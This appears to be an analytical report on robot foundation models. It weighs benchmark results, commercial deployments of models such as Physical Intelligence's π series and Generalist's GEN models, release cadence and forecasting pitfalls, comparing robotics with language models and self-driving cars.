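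An NVIDIA leaderboard for simulated tests has the same problem, even with much larger samples. On one group of tests, the model FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 314 of 640 attempts and Praxis-1 in 300, a difference too small to show which is better. On a second group, Praxis-1 succeeded in 187 of 390 attempts and FLUX 3 Action in 153, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Praxis-1 ranks higher overall, but these results give no reason to prefer it for the first group of tasks.

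RoboArena, which Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models on robots in different places. Arkhangelskiy describes it as ranking models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each direct comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. Laboratories don't need identical tables, as long as both models in a comparison are tested at the same one. But a rating only measures how a model does against the others, so a robot could rank first while failing at most of its tasks if its rivals failed more often. RoboArena's rankings also come without confidence intervals, so it is hard to know which leads would hold in another round of trials.

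In a simulated test from November, scores varied widely between tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gave nine language models control of a virtual humanoid, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial jobs. Each model had five practice runs per task before the scored runs, and wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a robot shelved a box, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

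The same test includes successive versions of three language models, which is rare in robotics.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 46.1 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 33.1 | 53.7 |

The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for unfinished tasks. The best model completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Each newer version gained at least 20 points on the same tasks and simulated body, and an outside company did the scoring. This is good evidence for the inheritance hypothesis, which holds that robots improve because general models do. But the gains didn't extend to picking up laundry, which shows that inheritance has limits.

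### Altered versions of familiar tests

A model can score high on a fixed test by memorizing it. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, provides both the training demonstrations and the test scenes. If a bowl always starts near the same spot, a model can learn one path to that spot and succeed without using much information about the bowl. NVIDIA raises this objection to robot benchmarks in general. When the training and test scenes come from the same simulator, a strong result may show only that the model has memorized the setup. Once every model scores above 90%, researchers also can't use the test to rank them.

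LIBERO-PRO changes the objects and surroundings in LIBERO's tasks so that a memorized path no longer leads to the right place. Even the 552-billion-parameter backbone in *ScaleVLA* averaged only 45.1% on it. A low score doesn't prove that a model was replaying movements, since it might have detected the change but failed to adapt. Watching the robot helps distinguish the two. A robot that reaches for the empty spot where the bowl used to be is relying on memory, but one that reaches for the bowl and drops it failed for another reason.

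How much a model's score drops depends on what the testers change. LIBERO-Plus, from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and three universities, varies seven things: camera angle, the robot's body, the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of the scene. ACE Robotics (2026) announced in June that its Kairos model led this test with 89.0, against 85.7 for π0.5. Both scores are far higher than those on LIBERO-PRO. But Kairos did best on lighting (97.7), noise (96.8) and background (95.8), and because none of those changes moves the bowl, a model that had memorized the path could pass all three. If the seven count equally, Kairos averaged about 83 on the other four, which include the layout and the instruction, where memorized movements are most likely to fail.

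PhAIL ran the same kind of test on a physical robot by moving the camera, and GR00T's completion rate fell by more than a third.

### Missing models and interested organizers

The models behind the boldest claims are mostly absent from these tests. Understanding Robots reports almost no independent evaluation of the top American robot models. Almost all the American entries on leaderboards like RoboDojo's come from organizations with a reason to release their models openly, such as Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. Physical Intelligence appears because it released π0.5, a model from April 2025. Outsiders have no comparable results for Generalist's GEN-1.5, Skild's S1 or Dyna's DYNA-2, so they rely on the companies' videos and blog posts. Because π0.5 is an older model, its slow picking in PhAIL is weak evidence about what π0.7 can do. Nobody outside these companies has confirmed that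 the newer models are as good as they appear.

Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for the 100 meters. Robots in that race ran into a barrier after the finish instead of slowing down as a runner would, and one caught fire. Epoch AI notes that most demonstrations show robots trained for a specific task in a specific setting, and advises against assuming that their skills transfer unless someone has shown it. The four objects in PhAIL all require the same basic action, and Positronic trained every model on those four objects, so the results can't show whether a model would learn a new job quickly.

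The organizers often have something to sell. Positronic runs every model in PhAIL through its own software, which it also offers to companies that want to use robots. Nebius, a cloud-computing company, is a founding partner, and Toloka, a data company, describes its part in the project in *Measuring real world performance in physical AI*. None of the four models in the May paper was Positronic's, so the company had no obvious reason to favor one. But all three companies benefit if customers conclude that robot models need careful testing and more training. Nvidia has a more direct interest, because it makes GR00T and also publishes RoboLab, a simulated benchmark.

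Publishing the raw evidence is a partial remedy. PhAIL releases synchronized video, the arm's recorded movements and the timing of each placement for every run, so anyone can check the results. The person who checked disputed timings knew which model was in control, but the operator who reported the number of items moved did not. Generalist and Physical Intelligence could offer the same assurance without releasing their weights by letting an outside team send camera images to their models and run the returned movements on its own arm.

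## Robot foundation models in commercial use

Outside testers can't run most of the newest robot models, but some companies already use models of this kind to pack orders and fold laundry. Over months of work, a robot encounters problems nobody planned for, such as a worn gripper or a torn package, that may never come up in twenty laboratory attempts. Commercial use also shows whether anyone will pay. Generalist called GEN-1 commercially viable based on its own tests, whereas a customer who renews a contract has compared the robot with the cost of hiring someone.

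Commercial use can hide weaknesses too. Suppliers pick sites that suit their robots, and a remote operator may take over when a robot gets stuck. MIT Technology Review's October 2026 report on humanoid robots found that demonstrations often obscure this help. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine also reported that Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, and that robots running VLAs are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Physical Intelligence's results for π0.7 on unfamiliar short tasks suggest otherwise, although the company ran those tests itself.

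Suppliers may also charge less than their robots cost them. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, had revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and lost $2.7 million on those sales before research and other costs, according to *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.50 on those sales for every dollar of revenue. Customers who buy at subsidized prices might not buy at prices that cover the supplier's costs.

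### Epoch AI's grades for 14 tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain 2026, for Epoch AI) grades 14 tasks by how close robots are to doing them commercially. It looks for evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and judges each task by the best robot available, humanoid or not. It excludes robots that follow a script or depend on a remote operator.

| Grade | What it means | Handling objects | Moving around |
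|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables in a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
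| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking and placing warehouse items | Navigating underwater |

Only one of the 11 handling tasks had left the laboratory, while all three navigation tasks had. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

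Foundation models have become the default for handling objects. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models trained for a single task in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, and the pretrained model matched or beat them on nearly every task. Bommasani and colleagues described a similar homogenization in language models after BERT, but robotics companies share only a general approach and still build their own models.

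Most tasks that robots already do commercially are simple enough for purpose-built systems to do well. Foundation models are the default for tasks where robots don't yet bring in much revenue, so the number of robots in commercial use is a poor measure of how well these models perform.

Warehouse picking succeeds partly because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of candy, works in an area without people and calls for help with the rare item it can't handle. Nobody can arrange a home that way, because its owner buys new pans and moves the furniture. Transfer therefore matters most in homes, where Rivière and Denain found good evidence of it for only two tasks, laundry and tidying.

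Epoch AI estimates that robots take 3 to 10 times as long as humans, and longer working hours make up for only some of that. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at a third of human speed does what a person would do in nearly seven hours, which is most of a shift. At a tenth of human speed, it does only two hours' worth, which may not pay for the machine. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can do something else while the robot slowly folds laundry.

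The review appeared on February 10, 2026, before GEN-1 and π0.7, so some of its grades may now be too low. Rivière and Denain wrote that nobody had deployed a robot commercially for the full range of basic clothing. The laundry grade was open to question by February 24, when the start-up Weave described its robots folding T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and pants for a San Francisco laundromat. But Weave's robots had remote human help, so they might not have met Epoch AI's definition of autonomy.

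### Four deployments with published figures

Few companies publish enough to show how well their robots work on the job. The four below are among the better documented, and nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves.

| Deployment | Published record | Human help | Model or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, packing online orders | A full shift at 96.4% autonomy | A remote team steps in | π0.6, tuned for packing |
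| Weave, folding laundry | Half as many interventions per load after a change in pretraining | Remote specialists correct folds | π0.6, tuned for folding |
| Dyna, folding towels | Over 200,000 towels in three months, with 99% accepted | Not reported | Simple, uniform items |
| Agility, moving totes | Over 100,000 totes at one warehouse since June 2024 | Not reported | One simple job |

Ultra and Weave both build on Physical Intelligence's general model. If autonomy means the share of working time a robot runs without help, as it does in Weave's results, Ultra's robot needed a person for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then help at most 27 robots, and fewer in practice because some would get stuck at the same time. That much help would not necessarily make a robot uneconomic, but Ultra published results from only one shift and presumably chose a good one.

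Ultra's comparison of successive models is more informative. In an article by Physical Intelligence, Ultra reports that throughput and reliability at its customers' sites improved significantly with each generation, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. Similarly, a software company's product can improve without a redesign when the company switches to a newer language model. Few other results in robotics come as close to what customers would see if robotics were following the path of language models. Ultra's results would be stronger evidence if it had published them somewhere other than the website of Physical Intelligence, its supplier.

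Weave's results suggest a limit to how general the model is. Weave had already tuned π0.6 on its own recordings, but when Physical Intelligence also added Weave's laundry data to the pretraining, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. A customer whose data the developer leaves out of pretraining would not get that improvement.

Dyna has the best evidence of long operation, though on easier work. Before its commercial deployment, its model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention and with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In the later deployment for ten commercial clients, a 99% acceptance rate on 200,000 towels would leave about 2,000 rejects, which a laundry can refold by hand. Because towels are so alike, this record doesn't show how well the model would fold a family's clothes.

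Agility Robotics (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. That total is less impressive as a rate, since it could be as few as 120 totes a day over the 28 months since June 2024. The company also reports over 65,000 operating hours across nine facilities, but without the number of interventions, those hours show only that the robots kept running.

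Agility's accounts show little sign of broad demand either. According to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, about 64% of its 2025 revenue came from related parties, and an investor's purchase of five robots reportedly made up more than half of the total. Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,000, less than the $500,000 Agility charges for a single proof of concept. Agility has orders worth over $300 million for its next model, Digit 5, but they depend on the robot meeting undisclosed targets for production, availability and accuracy in placing objects.

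### Building on Physical Intelligence's model

The product test requires outside companies to run products on a shared model after light adaptation. On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a beta version of an API, a service through which other companies' software can use its models. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings of a task and fine-tunes the model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The customer's robot then sends its observations over the internet and receives movement commands. Companies could already download π0 and π0.5, but they had to arrange their own computing power and training software.

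The customer still does much of the work. Someone has to demonstrate the task, test the model on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, a Japanese article about the launch, adds that customers must connect and adjust their robots, check them on site and deal with failures. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that the application form asks how many hours of teleoperation data the company has collected.

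Physical Intelligence names 18 companies that have worked with it or had early access to its API, including Ultra, Weave, CloudChef and Chef Robotics. The companies' robots portion food in commercial kitchens, harvest strawberries and, for an unnamed partner, help feed cows. Another partner, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck. The loader has no operator inside, but the description doesn't rule out a remote operator. The delivery-robot company Robot.com had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers by June and was working with Physical Intelligence on a custom model for the robots, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026).

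Almond, which builds two-armed robots, offers the best example of light adaptation. After four days with the API, its team had a model that could remove rough edges from spacers, small parts used in the robot itself. Building controllers and training a model from scratch would take far longer. But a video of one robot finishing spacers doesn't show how often it fails, or whether Almond would trust it to run overnight.

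The partners' use of the model also doesn't show what it is worth to them. Physical Intelligence isn't yet charging them for API access, according to a newsletter writer cited by Understanding Robots. Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company had no revenue. Investors had valued it at $11.5 billion earlier in the year (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The increase reflects investors' expectations, which may turn out to be right, but it isn't evidence of sales.

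Ultra describes its robots as revenue-generating, so someone is paying for work that Physical Intelligence's model performs. Skild AI, another developer of robot models, said in September that its annual run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had passed $100 million. It is unclear how much a company like Ultra would pay for Physical Intelligence's model alone, and whether that would cover the cost of developing it.

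### GPT-3's API and ChatGPT's spread

GPT-3's API was OpenAI's first commercial product. Customers described a task in text, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempted it immediately. Physical Intelligence sells its model in much the same way through the Pi API, but most users have to collect recordings and fine-tune the model first, much as engineers fine-tuned GPT-1. By October one start-up, Dream Labs, was offering a robot API that needed no fine-tuning, but only for fixed robots with two arms.

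Robots also depend more on their network connection than chatbots do. A half-second delay that would annoy a chatbot's user could make a moving robot arm hurt someone. Physical Intelligence reports network problems at some early sites. Sunday Robotics moved its model from the cloud onto its home robot after finding that unreliable Wi-Fi limited what the robot could do. But customers can copy a model's weights more easily when it runs on their own machines, so developers have a reason to keep their best models in the cloud.

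No robot model has spread the way ChatGPT did after November 2022. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that the public, and even most AI researchers, have no robot equivalent to try for themselves. ChatGPT's users already owned the phones and computers they needed, but manufacturers have to build every robot. They shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than 6,000 years to ship 100 million, the number of users ChatGPT gained in two months. Factories will expand, and one robot can serve many people, but no robot model could spread as fast as ChatGPT did, however good it was.

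Sales figures overstate how much useful work robots do, because many of the robots shipped aren't doing ordinary jobs. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a reprinted briefing from The Economist, cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

Language models also improved for years before most people used one. ChatGPT came out more than two years after GPT-3, and anyone who judged the field in 2021 by its number of users would have missed much of its progress.

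### Costs and delays outside the model

*The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* (Jacobs) cites an estimate by McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots. The rest goes on installation and on systems that protect people from heavy, fast-moving equipment. By that estimate, halving the price of the robot would cut the total by only about 10%. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, but a lower robot price doesn't reduce installation costs.

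In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, Bloomberg columnist Black (2026) calculates that early customers for Agility's Digit 5 will pay $100,000 a year per robot. He sees a mismatch with the $125,000 Agility spent on materials for each robot of the previous model, but this compares a yearly payment with a one-time cost. Over a three-year contract, Agility would receive $300,000 per robot, more than twice that materials cost, though it also has to assemble, deliver and service the machine.

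Safety approval also takes time. Earlier versions of Digit have to work behind barriers, which take up space and keep the robot away from many jobs. Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people. If the robot encounters a safety situation it can't interpret, it puts down its load and squats. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* reports that standards bodies are still writing the first international safety standard for humanoids. The company expects to deliver the first Digit 5 robots in the first half of 2027.

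This delay is partly due to the model. In NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*, a representative of Brain Corp, which makes floor-cleaning robots, describes VLAs and world models as black boxes that don't always behave the same way twice. He considers them nowhere close to the required level of safety. His company sells robots for narrow tasks, and general robots could compete with them, but his objection is sound because a model can become more capable without becoming any easier to certify.

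Robots also wear out. The start-up Reflex wants the wires in its humanoids to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about a year and a half. The robot would then have to stand idle while somebody replaced the wire. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) lists breakdowns and repair costs among the problems that will become obvious once companies try to use robots widely.

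Most of these costs would remain even if the model were perfect, so slow adoption is weak evidence against progress in the models. Fast adoption could overstate progress, because a warehouse might buy a thousand robots that only move totes. Intervention rates at a single site are better evidence if the robot and the job stay the same while the supplier updates the model. Ultra and Weave report that their intervention rates improved between π0.5 and π0.6. If several later models brought them no further improvement while their robots still needed frequent help, that would be much stronger evidence against progress in the models than low sales.

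## Forecasting from releases a few months apart

Short gaps between releases don't by themselves show that robotics is repeating the history of language models at a faster pace. Ultra's packing robots went through three generations of Physical Intelligence's models in just over a year. SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) reports that GEN-1 arrived "merely five months after" GEN-0, a third of the 15 months OpenAI took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

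### Release dates and what they leave out

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 11, 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 1,020 |
| π0 | October 31, 2024 | |
| π0.5 | April 22, 2025 | 173 |
| π∗0.6 | November 17, 2025 | 209 |
| π0.7 | April 16, 2026 | 150 |
| GEN-0 | November 4, 2025 | |
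| GEN-1 | April 2, 2026 | 149 |
| GEN-1.5 | August 2026, by the 20th | At most 140 |

The π dates come from Physical Intelligence's list of releases, and the GEN-0 date comes from *Generalist GEN-0*, a web summary of the announcement. Generalist gives only the month for GEN-1.5, August, but Harvey was already writing about it on August 20.

Short gaps between releases don't necessarily mean fast progress. From 2018 to 2023, each gap between OpenAI's numbered GPT models was about twice as long as the one before, yet the models went from needing separate training for each task to holding conversations with the public. The gaps grew partly because OpenAI gave new whole numbers only to large improvements. The table leaves out the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, such as GPT-3.5.

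Robot companies choose their version numbers just as freely. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that let its models carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes, and two weeks later a method for practicing precise tasks in a few hours. It gave neither a new model number. If it had called them π0.65 and π0.68, the average gap between releases from π∗0.6 to π0.7 would have fallen from 150 days to 50 without any change to the robots.

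In mid-October, 180 days after π0.7, Physical Intelligence still had not listed a model with a higher number. But it now offers its latest model through its API and plans to keep updating the model, so a customer's robot could improve several times without adding a row to the table.

Training runs also overlap. Generalist AI began pretraining GEN-1.5 in parallel with GEN-1 and continued for over eight months, so the run must have started by about December 2025, more than three months before GEN-1 came out. The gap between the two releases is much shorter than the time it took to train GEN-1.5. A company that starts an eight-month run every four months will release a model every four months. If it had enough money to start one every two months, it could release models twice as often, even if each run still took eight months and each model improved less on the last.

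Companies also have reasons to announce a model at a particular time. CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* cites GEN-1.5 as one reason Generalist's valuation in funding talks rose from $2 billion to nearly $3 billion in August.

### An extrapolation to one failure in 540,000

Results might seem a better basis for a forecast than dates. GEN-1's average failure rate on three tasks was 1%, compared with 36% for GEN-0 five months earlier. If failures keep falling by the same factor every five months, the failure rate t months after GEN-0 is

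f(t) = 0.36 × (1/36)^(t/5)

A 36-fold drop is a little over five halvings, so the failure rate halves about once a month. The formula gives one failure in 3,600 attempts by September 2026 and one in 540,000 by April 2027, a year after GEN-1. A robot that reliable, folding a box every 12 seconds day and night, would average more than two months between failures.

Two points can't show what kind of curve they lie on, so they give no reason to expect this. A straight line through the success rates fits just as well. Success rose from 64% to 99%, or seven percentage points a month, so the line passes 100% within days of GEN-1 and reaches 106% after a month. A failure rate that falls quickly and then levels off at 0.9% also fits.

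The failure rate quite likely has a floor, since some failures have little to do with the model. If one cardboard box in a thousand arrives with a torn flap that no robot could fold, even a perfect model can't bring the failure rate below 0.1%. Grippers also wear out. Nobody would notice such failures when the overall failure rate is 36%, but they would make up almost all failures long before the rate fell to one in 540,000.

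The forecast is also very sensitive to the last result. If Generalist made 100 attempts at each of three tasks and failed once at each, the results would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%.

| GEN-1's true failure rate | Forecast for April 2027 |
|---|---|
| 3% | One failure in 13,000 |
| 1% | One failure in 540,000 |
| 0.3% | One failure in 33 million |

If GEN-1's rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, the forecast for a year later is uncertain by a factor of 2,500, because a lower rate makes the curve both start lower and slope more steeply.

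Generalist also changed several things between the two models, and a company can make some kinds of change only once. For example, GEN-1 added practice through reinforcement learning. The next model can practice more or better, but it can't repeat the gain from adding practice for the first time. Even a change in how people use a model can look like years of progress. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), π0.7 succeeded at the air-fryer task 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when people guided it, a 19-fold drop in failures with no change to the model.

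The three tasks were also probably among the easier ones for GEN-1. A forecast based on them gives little indication of when a robot will manage the harder tasks, which will determine how useful the robot is.

Testing the forecast would take a long time. By the rule of three, a robot would need about 1.6 million successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 540,000 attempts. At GEN-1's speed, that would take 228 days of nonstop folding. If failures were halving every month, the model would be more than seven months out of date when the test ended.

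A third result would help, but Generalist AI's announcement of GEN-1.5 gives no success rates for vacuums, boxes or phones. It reports success rates for learning ten other tasks from one demonstration. Because this is a different test, plotting its 59% after the earlier 64% and 99% would wrongly suggest a sharp drop in performance.

### A line through three points

π0 took about 34 seconds to fold a box in October 2024, GEN-0 took about the same in November 2025, and GEN-1 took 12.1 seconds in April 2026. If we fit a straight line to the logarithm of these times, the best estimate is that folding time halves every 14 months.

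The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how far the points scatter around the line. A line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope, so three points leave one degree of freedom, meaning one independent piece of information about the scatter. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is

b ± t × SE(b)

where b is the fitted slope, SE(b) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that depends on the degrees of freedom. With plenty of data, t is about 2. With three points it is 12.7, because a single piece of information could easily make the scatter look much smaller than it is.

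For the folding times, b is 0.071 halvings a month with a standard error of 0.068, which gives an interval from minus 0.79 to 0.93. The three results are therefore compatible with folding time halving every month or doubling every six weeks. The calculation assumes that the scatter is random, which is generous for times that one of the companies selected.

A fourth point would help a lot, since the multiplier falls to 4.3 with four points and 3.2 with five. Physical Intelligence has released four numbered models, so it could get four points by running all of them on the same task, with the same robot and the same scoring.

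Developers could get more data points without waiting for more releases by saving a version of a model each month during a long training run and testing every version on the same robot. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5's prediction error on held-back data kept falling over eight months, and that the number of gradient steps the model needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and finally to one. Success rates for those versions on a fixed set of tasks would be much better evidence of a trend than the gap between GEN-1 and GEN-1.5. They still wouldn't isolate the effect of more training, because the company also changed the model during the run.

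### Language models' longer record

Forecasters of language models have far more data than forecasters of robotics, and they still disagree about the rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR calculated how long the horizon took to double, and the result depended on which models it included.

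| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the doubling times. Forecasts for two years ahead differ by a factor of more than 20, although they all come from the same measurements. The shortest window is best if progress has sped up, and the longest is best if 2024 and 2025 were an unusually good stretch. A forecaster has to judge which is true on other grounds, such as whether companies can keep increasing their spending on training.

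A forecaster who applies a rate from language models to robots therefore has to choose among three before considering whether robots will follow any of them.

### Time horizons for physical tasks

METR made an early attempt at a comparable measure for physical tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included Tesla's driver-assistance system alongside software, mathematics and other computer work. The system's time horizon was doubling about every 20 months, while METR's main series for software had been doubling about every seven months.

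A time horizon for driving can be calculated from how often a person has to take over. If takeovers happen at random, once every m minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). That chance falls to one half when t is about 0.69m, so a car that needs help once an hour on average has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes.

The same approach works for folding boxes. GEN-0 succeeded 81% of the time, so it had an even chance of folding about three boxes in a row. GEN-1, at 99%, had an even chance of folding 69 in a row. On this measure, the horizon doubled about every five weeks, which looks far faster than any rate in METR's table.

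But 69 boxes are the same short task repeated 69 times. Longer software tasks are usually also harder, because the model has to plan more and keep track of earlier decisions. The household equivalent would be cleaning a kitchen, where the robot has to find things, remember what it has washed and deal with whatever is in the sink. Physical Intelligence's figure of more than ten minutes for tasks with its memory system is closer to this, but it measures the robot's time, not a person's. If a robot works at a third of a person's speed, a job that takes it ten minutes would take a person about three minutes.

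Newer attempts don't yet provide a series of comparable results over time. Epoch AI's grades for 14 physical tasks cover only February 2026. If Epoch AI graded the same tasks every year, anyone could count how many had moved from the laboratory to paid work, but the grades are ranked categories and wouldn't give a doubling time. PhAIL's results from May and November can't be compared. The simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis compares two versions of each of three language models, and a trend line through two points leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating its error.

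### From a driverless demonstration to a taxi service

Self-driving cars are the obvious example of a robot technology that looked almost ready for years. In 2007, six vehicles completed the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 60-mile course with traffic on a closed air base. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public streets in Austin. The project became Waymo, which didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, and didn't open its service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024.

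The first public service came 13 years after the Urban Challenge and five years after the ride in Austin. Industry leaders had expected it sooner. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip did not take place.

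Rare failures help explain the delay. A car can complete a 60-mile course even if it makes a dangerous mistake every thousand miles. A taxi fleet drives a thousand miles in a few hours, so its developers have to find and fix problems that no demonstration is long enough to reveal. At METR's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, making mistakes a thousand times rarer would take almost 17 years. Waymo took less time, using more sensors and detailed maps of a limited area.

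Robots that fold laundry may not have to wait as long as self-driving cars, because their mistakes usually do little harm. A laundry can refold a bad towel, and a remote worker can help a stuck robot, but a car at 40 miles an hour has to respond correctly right away. Dyna's folding robots already work for paying customers with about one towel in a hundred rejected, a failure rate no city would accept from a taxi. Humanoids that work next to people or carry heavy loads are more comparable to cars.

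In another respect, robots have a harder problem than self-driving cars. A car has to control little more than its steering and speed while avoiding contact, whereas a robot hand may have 22 joints to control and has to touch things to do its work. Roads also vary much less than kitchen cupboards, and they have signs and rules.

The history of self-driving also shows that a service can grow very fast even after a long delay in launching. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. A forecaster who extended the previous ten years in a straight line would not have predicted this.

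### Forecasters and their records

Jensen Huang has made the best-known forecasts about robotics' "ChatGPT moment". At the CES trade show in January 2025, he said it was "around the corner". A year later, he said in his keynote that it was "nearly here", but Nvidia's press release for the same event quoted him as saying it "is here", as Fortune noticed.

These statements are hard to score because Huang gave neither a date nor a test. If "around the corner" meant within a year, his 2025 statement was right only if the press release is correct. According to the article, the models behind ChatGPT had already existed for several years, and the moment owed much to the user experience. Nvidia supplies chips and software to robot developers, so it benefits when they and their investors believe the moment is close.

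Rodney Brooks has taken more risk with his forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year he thought something might happen. For a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, he predicted no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. He expected capable robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped for them by 2040.

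Brooks was right to doubt the self-driving industry's dates, but one of his own seems to have been too cautious. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo arguably offered this in San Francisco in 2024. Forecasts that something won't happen before a given year are also fairly safe, since only an early arrival can prove them wrong and the forecaster can always choose a later year. In January 2026 he added that robots in actual use would still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for customers.

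Surveys of researchers reduce the influence of any one person's interests, but they don't have a great record on physical tasks either. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would perform various tasks. The median answer for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee was 5.6 years, or about 2022. In February 2026, Epoch AI still graded basic laundry as a laboratory result.

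### Current forecasts

A larger survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Two of its questions cover physical work, though the survey isn't specifically about robots. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they put the 50% point at 2116.

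Those answers are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Both dates had also moved since a similar survey a year earlier, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Researchers' opinions about the distant future evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded and on recent news. The survey also predates every π and GEN model, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about how uncertain any median date is.

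Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, gave a more specific forecast in the summer of 2026. He told a conference in Beijing that humanoids could be three to ten years away from handling most tasks in unfamiliar places on command, that is, between 2029 and 2036, according to CzechCrunch, which cites CNBC. The two main obstacles he named were transferring skills between tasks and managing the most delicate parts of a movement. According to TechRadar's headline, he said the breakthrough could come in 2027, so his reported forecasts span nearly a decade. Wang sells more humanoids than almost anyone, and a forecast of up to ten years doesn't obviously help him sell them, so his caution is more credible than Huang's enthusiasm.

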